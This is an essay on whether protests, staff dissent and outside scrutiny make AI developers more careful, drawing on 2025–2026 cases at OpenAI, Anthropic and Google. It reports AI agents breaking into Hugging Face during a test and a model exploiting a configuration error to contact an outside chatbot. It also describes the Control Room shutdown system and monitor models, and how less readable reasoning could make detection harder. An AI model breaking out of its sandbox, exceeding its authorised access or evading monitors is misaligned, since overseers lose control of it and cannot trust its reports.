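AI developers have many customers, but each has little power. Someone who cancels a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription costs OpenAI $240 a year. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for talent in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. If a developer values one of these researchers at $100 million, losing that person hurts it about as much as 400,000 people cancelling for a year. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their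 best researchers, so investors may worry about staff dissent even if they don't worry about catastrophe.

Unlike customers, staff can also see whether anyone is watching a dangerous model during its tests, so they are more likely to press developers about catastrophic risk. Customer pressure tends to change the product.

Lawsuits can also change a product without making stronger models safer. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI over his suicide, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. These may protect other children, but they don't affect whether a much more capable model could escape its developer's control.

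Fear of regulation can change a company's political positions before it changes its models. According to Curi, OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Employees said they had helped push the company toward these positions. OpenAI said its policies depended on what it was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the leading companies said executives had also adapted to the political backlash. Once executives see some regulation as inevitable, they have more to gain from shaping it than from opposing all of it.

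### What protests did to other companies

Research on older protests suggests that publicity hurts a company more than crowd size does. King and Soule (2007), in *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs*, studied protests against American companies that *The New York Times* covered between 1962 and 1990. The company's share price fell by 0.4% to 1.0% on average, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after, and it fell further when the story was longer, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. BYU News' *BYU study stock prices drop when protests make headlines* reports that large protests and boycotts did no more damage than others, though King and Soule had expected them to. Protests had more influence when they concerned a group the company depended on, such as shareholders (ScienceBlog, *Stock prices plunge when social protests strike*).

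A fall of 0.4% to 1.0% would take $5 billion to $12.5 billion off the value of a company worth $1.25 trillion, as OpenAI hopes to be. However, the study covered only protests reported in a national newspaper, and a lower share price doesn't prove that a company changed its conduct. Investors may also dislike a protest but not object to caution, and Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its six-week delay.

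In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009 to study whether they give in to activists. They argue that a company under repeated attack first tries to protect its reputation, for example by setting up a committee on social issues or publishing reports on its own behaviour. These measures give independent monitors more power and make the company easier to hold to account, so it becomes more receptive to the next group of activists, even if its leaders only wanted better publicity.

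A campaign can also succeed after it seems to have failed. In 2011 activist shareholders asked McDonald's to replace its foam cups. They lost the vote, but won enough support to get the company's attention. Within two years it began using paper cups in its American restaurants, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015).

Admitting outside evaluators could also make AI developers more careful. OpenAI let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI may have wanted to reassure the public, but evaluators who have seen the records can contradict the company's account of them, which would make it harder for the company to ignore the next warning.

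The study can't prove that activists caused the change, because they chose their targets. A company whose leaders were already becoming more sympathetic might have both drawn more campaigns and made more concessions. Most of the demands were also easier to meet than a demand that an AI developer slow down its main product. Slowing down could give a rival developer a chance to take over the world, a risk that a restaurant doesn't face when it replaces its cups.

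Giving in to pressure may also attract further demands. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017), in *Taking Aim*, tracked activists' dealings with 300 large companies over fifteen years. They found that activists were most likely to target the companies that had been most receptive or most resistant, and least likely to target those in between. A developer that knows this might refuse a reasonable demand because it expects a harder one to follow. The finding also gives some support to Alexander's worry that criticism falls on companies capable of shame, although it suggests that the most resistant companies are targeted too.

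Moderate critics may benefit from having radical allies. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in two online experiments, published in 2022, with 2,772 participants in total. People read about a moderate group campaigning for animal rights or against climate change, and some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but people supported that group more if they had also read about the radical one. The effect came from the radical group's tactics, such as damaging property, rather than its goals. Next to such a group, the moderates seemed less extreme, and participants identified with them more.

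These experiments measured what people thought immediately after reading about clearly separate groups. In real life the groups are easier to confuse. After the attack on Altman's home, for example, PauseAI had to distance itself from the suspect. The experiments also measured public support, not how a frightened executive responds. Extreme tactics could make the public more sympathetic to moderate advocates while making the company less willing to meet them.

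### Wiblin's case for pressure

Wiblin argues that people who hold AI companies to account have achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort. He wants employees to object loudly and sometimes resign, journalists to investigate, and experts and campaigners to explain what companies are doing wrong. This works, he says, because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that their staff will decide they are the bad guys, which would make talented people harder to hire and keep. He also thinks events may soon move too fast to wait for legislation.

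Employees seem to have become more willing to speak up. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a guess by Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, that 8–10% of staff at leading developers had signed a petition asking the government to pace AI development. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and attacked the company's safety practices, several former colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns and kept their jobs.

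The three scandals Wiblin discusses give his argument mixed support. Anthropic promised to revise its draft bill after an outcry, but he says the revision it described would still not let states halt a dangerous model. So the company quickly conceded a part of the bill that mattered less to him.

The second scandal was OpenAI's firing of Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter, the three asked the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety staff talk openly with those elsewhere. OpenAI maintained that the three had mishandled sensitive information. It said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ. This response to public pressure was mostly a promise to continue existing policies.

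The third was the discovery that Google DeepMind had staff sign contracts forbidding them for life to criticise anything Google does, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). A similar scandal at OpenAI in 2024 is one of the best examples for Wiblin's side. Departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo left without signing. After journalists exposed the agreements, Altman admitted that the clause existed and said the company was changing it, according to Lider's *Glavni ljudi napuštaju Altmanov Open AI zbog zabrinutosti za sigurnost*.

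OpenAI could easily grant that demand. Everyone could understand it, it required little of the company, and refusing would have made every current employee wonder about their own shares. The change also seems to have lasted, since the three researchers criticised OpenAI publicly within days of losing their jobs. But soon after Altman's admission, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for much more, in a letter described in Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. Their requests included an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board and to regulators, and protection for people who go public when internal channels fail. In 2026 Wiblin still wanted Congress to protect AI whistleblowers, which suggests that the harder demands remained unmet.

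### Concessions that lasted and concessions that didn't

Google made the most famous concession to employees over AI. In 2018 several thousand of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. The signatories wanted Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI weapons.

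Google dropped that pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose, and agreed to change or remove safety barriers on request, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #166*. The deal surprised and enraged some employees, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The original victory had lasted less than seven years, and it had not stopped the Pentagon from continuing Project Maven with other contractors.

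A more important question for catastrophic risk was who would control OpenAI. The company began as a non-profit, and in December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. Former employees, academics and charities objected in open letters, and Elon Musk sued. In May 2025 OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control. The company completed the restructuring that October, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions. One condition lets a safety committee of the non-profit's board stop the release of a model.

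The attorneys general probably mattered most, because they could have gone to court to block the plan. Public critics helped by giving them arguments and attention. How much the concession reduces risk depends on whether the non-profit's board uses its power, and at first nearly the same people sat on the business's board. By late 2026 the non-profit's board included Paul Christiano, who wants development to slow down, so the concession has at least put a serious critic in a position to influence the company. OpenAI has postponed its public listing until 2027, and new shareholders may test the arrangement.

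A boycott also won a concession from OpenAI in early 2026. OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon just after Anthropic refused to let officials use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. Many people cancelled ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. Within days Altman admitted that he had rushed the deal, and OpenAI kept the contract but added a clause against intentionally using its models to spy on Americans. Outsiders cannot check how the military uses the models, so they cannot tell whether the clause works. But the boycott did reward a company that had accepted a loss for its principles, the reverse of the selection effect that Alexander feared.

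Developers have also made promises about electricity. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay enough for power that its data centres wouldn't raise its neighbours' bills. Anthropic made a similar promise in February, and several large companies signed a White House pledge in March. These promises don't make any model safer, and they could speed up development if they persuaded more towns to accept data centres. That doesn't seem to have happened so far, since local opposition rose sharply in the following months.

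| Case | What critics wanted | What changed | Whether it lasted | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | No work on weapons or war | Google left the project and ruled out AI weapons | Until February 2025 | Small, because other companies did the work |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Freedom for former staff to speak | OpenAI stopped threatening their shares | Apparently | Indirect, by making warnings easier |
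| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Control by the non-profit | The non-profit kept control, with power over releases | So far | Possibly large, if the board uses its power |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, 2026 | No contract, or strict limits | A clause against domestic surveillance | Outsiders can't check | Small, though surveillance could help someone seize power |
| Data-centre electricity, 2026 | No increase in local bills | Promises to pay more of the cost | Too early to judge | None, or slightly harmful if it speeds up building |

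Only one case in the table had a potentially large effect on catastrophic risk, and it was also the only one in which officials had legal power over the company. Google's staff won a promise from the company but could not make later managers keep it.

### Why OpenAI paused in 2026

The strongest evidence that developers can become more careful comes from OpenAI's decisions between July and September 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. In September, another model exploited a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused again. At the end of the month, it decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also suspended some tests that gave its models internet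 access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

The models' own behaviour best explains both pauses, which followed break-ins or escapes and led to remedies that fitted those accidents. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with its models cut off from the internet. A company that mainly wanted to calm the public would probably have addressed jobs, children or electricity, which people complain about far more often.

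Public opinion changed too late to explain the first pause, which came in August. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in the week after Coxon's resignation in September as it had in the previous year. Even then, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Public anger could still have influenced the decision on GPT-6.1, which came a few weeks later.

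Government scrutiny probably contributed, but officials did not all want the same thing. The Hugging Face break-in drew questions from state, local and federal officials, including the White House. But Mowshowitz notes in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* that when Trump invited Amodei to dinner in September, Trump planned to argue against slowing down. Companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House after both pauses.

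Staff played a clearer part in the decision on GPT-6.1. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that OpenAI withheld the model because of security concerns its researchers had raised. The company said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what it had done. But the same article describes earlier staff warnings that achieved nothing, so staff seem to have gained influence only after the break-ins proved them right.

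An incident and public pressure can also strengthen each other's effect. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $200 million, and the company thinks carrying on has a 5% chance of causing a public accident that would cost it $1 billion in lost customers, resignations and lawsuits. Its expected loss is $50 million, so it carries on. If a break-in convinces it that the chance is 15%, the expected loss rises to $150 million, still less than the cost of a pause. If public anger instead triples the cost of an accident to $3 billion, the expected loss is also $150 million. With both changes it is $450 million, and the company pauses. In this example, neither change would have been enough alone, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the decision each explains.

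### What OpenAI did next

The pauses were short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, less than two months after withholding its predecessor. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI had also released the original Astra after the first pause, although tests could not establish that it was safe.

Some of the precautions lasted longer than the pauses. OpenAI built a system called Control Room that can stop a model anywhere in its research network within 35 seconds. Each research task has its own identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer. If someone stops the task, Control Room blocks those requests. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails until it works again. Any task in which a model acts as an agent also needs an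 approved argument that it is safe.

During training, a second model monitors the first and can signal Control Room to stop it. OpenAI says this kind of monitor caught the September escape. The system directly addresses a danger that customers never see, so it is more valuable than most of the responses in the table. It still depends on the monitor detecting the problem, and a model that can do serious damage in 35 seconds could do so before it is stopped.

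OpenAI also improved its security against human attackers. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to a Reuters report republished by NDTV. The timing again suggests the break-ins prompted the change. OpenAI had another embarrassing reason to act, because in July outside researchers had used a rival's AI model to get into its internal systems.

In November OpenAI published measurements of how well its models predict text after the first stage of their training. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped these measurements would help developers agree on common limits. OpenAI gave up something valuable by publishing them, because competitors could see how far it had got. But the measure is hard to compare between companies. It also leaves out later stages of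 training, so a developer could keep within a limit on it and still make its models much more capable.

By late November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep some future models inside the companies or to stop training more advanced ones. Exame notes that neither company had decided on a general halt. Anthropic's later postponement was the largest step, and Amodei said no incident had caused it. UA.News reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving model capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, and had begun training sensitive models on separate computers to make their weights harder to steal. Anthropic seems to have acted on what it expected to happen, which OpenAI had mostly failed to do before July.

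Anthropic also gave outside evaluators more access. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company and found that Anthropic's AI was improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing more of the work. Anthropic removed much of METR's report before publication. Some removals may have protected trade secrets or security, but the cuts left the public with an incomplete account of a process that could become very dangerous.

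### The warnings OpenAI ignored

OpenAI's record before July 2026 is evidence against the view that staff pressure usually works. Months before the break-ins, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Frenkel and colleagues report that the executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The executives added no new security measures. OpenAI said that it took such concerns seriously but needed to move faster on security.

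Some OpenAI employees had complained about security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to NDTV, and several concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about how easily China could steal the company's work. He shared it with board members after an outsider broke into the company's messaging system. Yet in July 2026 researchers could still reach the internal store that held most of the company's code.

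Public resignations achieved little more in 2024. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the team working on controlling AI smarter than humans, left OpenAI in May. Leike complained that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman replied that it was fine if safety work delayed releases, as Axios reported in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its work across other departments.

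Kokotajlo had a similar experience in private. In 2023 he suggested to Altman that OpenAI should put more effort into safety and less into launching products. He says Altman claimed to agree, but very little changed. By April 2025 two heads of OpenAI's catastrophic risk team had left the role in under a year, neither with a public announcement from the company, and OpenAI had spread the team's work across several others, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. (OpenAI said it had put a committee in charge of safety decisions, so the departures alone don't prove that it became less careful.)

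These cases are a problem for Wiblin's argument because people remember the campaigns that produced a result. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the two employees' emails until the models had escaped. If many more warnings went unanswered at other companies, staff pressure could succeed much less often than it seems to. On the other hand, private warnings are the easiest for a company to ignore, so their failure may support Wiblin's advice to speak publicly.

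Speaking publicly has become riskier, though. Two of the three researchers OpenAI fired had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that remaining employees can't tell whether OpenAI's stated reasons are true, because a company that had retaliated would also deny it.

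The three had also worried about a less visible danger. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can read it to see whether a model is planning something harmful. OpenAI recently changed its models' design so that they can think more before writing each piece of this text. The change seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave less of their reasoning readable. Control Room can stop a model after a monitor catches it, but the new design could make that detection harder.

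A company can make its website, electricity bills and release dates more acceptable to the public while its models become harder to understand. Few protesters have heard of this problem, and it is hard to explain on a placard. Public pressure will therefore fail to address some of the worst dangers unless people with inside knowledge tell the public what to ask for.

### Copying Henry Spira

Some people worried about AI want to copy Henry Spira, an American campaigner who persuaded large companies to reduce animal testing. He is a useful model because he combined public confrontation with modest, precise demands. In the late 1970s he asked the cosmetics company Revlon to pay for research into alternatives to a test in which laboratories put chemicals into rabbits' eyes. He tried to negotiate in private for more than a year. When that failed, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in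 1980 to ask how many rabbits Revlon blinded "for beauty's sake".

That December, Revlon agreed to give $750,000 to Rockefeller University for the research, and Spira ended the campaign against the company. Other cosmetics companies soon contributed to similar work. Spira avoided treating executives as villains so that they could agree without humiliation, and he chose demands they could meet while staying in business.

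This method addresses the problem McDonnell and colleagues found, that conceding to one campaign attracts more. A company has more reason to concede if it trusts the campaigner to stop. The method also avoids some of the hostility that Critch fears.

For AI, the hard part would be choosing what to demand. OpenAI could easily accept the three researchers' recommendations because they let the company decide what counted as an open culture or enough monitoring. Spira would probably have asked for something that outsiders could check. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model unless METR confirmed that people could still follow the model's reasoning, and to publish METR's conclusion even if it was embarrassing, so that everyone would know whether the company had kept its word.

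Supporters of such campaigns disagree about their main purpose. Some want to slow companies directly until researchers know how to control advanced AI. Others expect the campaigns to help mostly by building political support for standards that every developer must meet. Such standards would do more to prevent a careless rival from overtaking a company that yielded to pressure, but they depend on lawmakers acting in time.

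Spira's victories may be hard to repeat against AI developers. Revlon's first concession was tiny for a company of its size and gave its rivals no important advantage, whereas a developer that paused for long could lose its lead. Revlon also kept testing on animals until 1989, nine years after the advertisement. If Kokotajlo is right that superintelligence could arrive in 2027, AI campaigners can't count on having nine years, and they would have to start with much bigger demands than Spira's first one.
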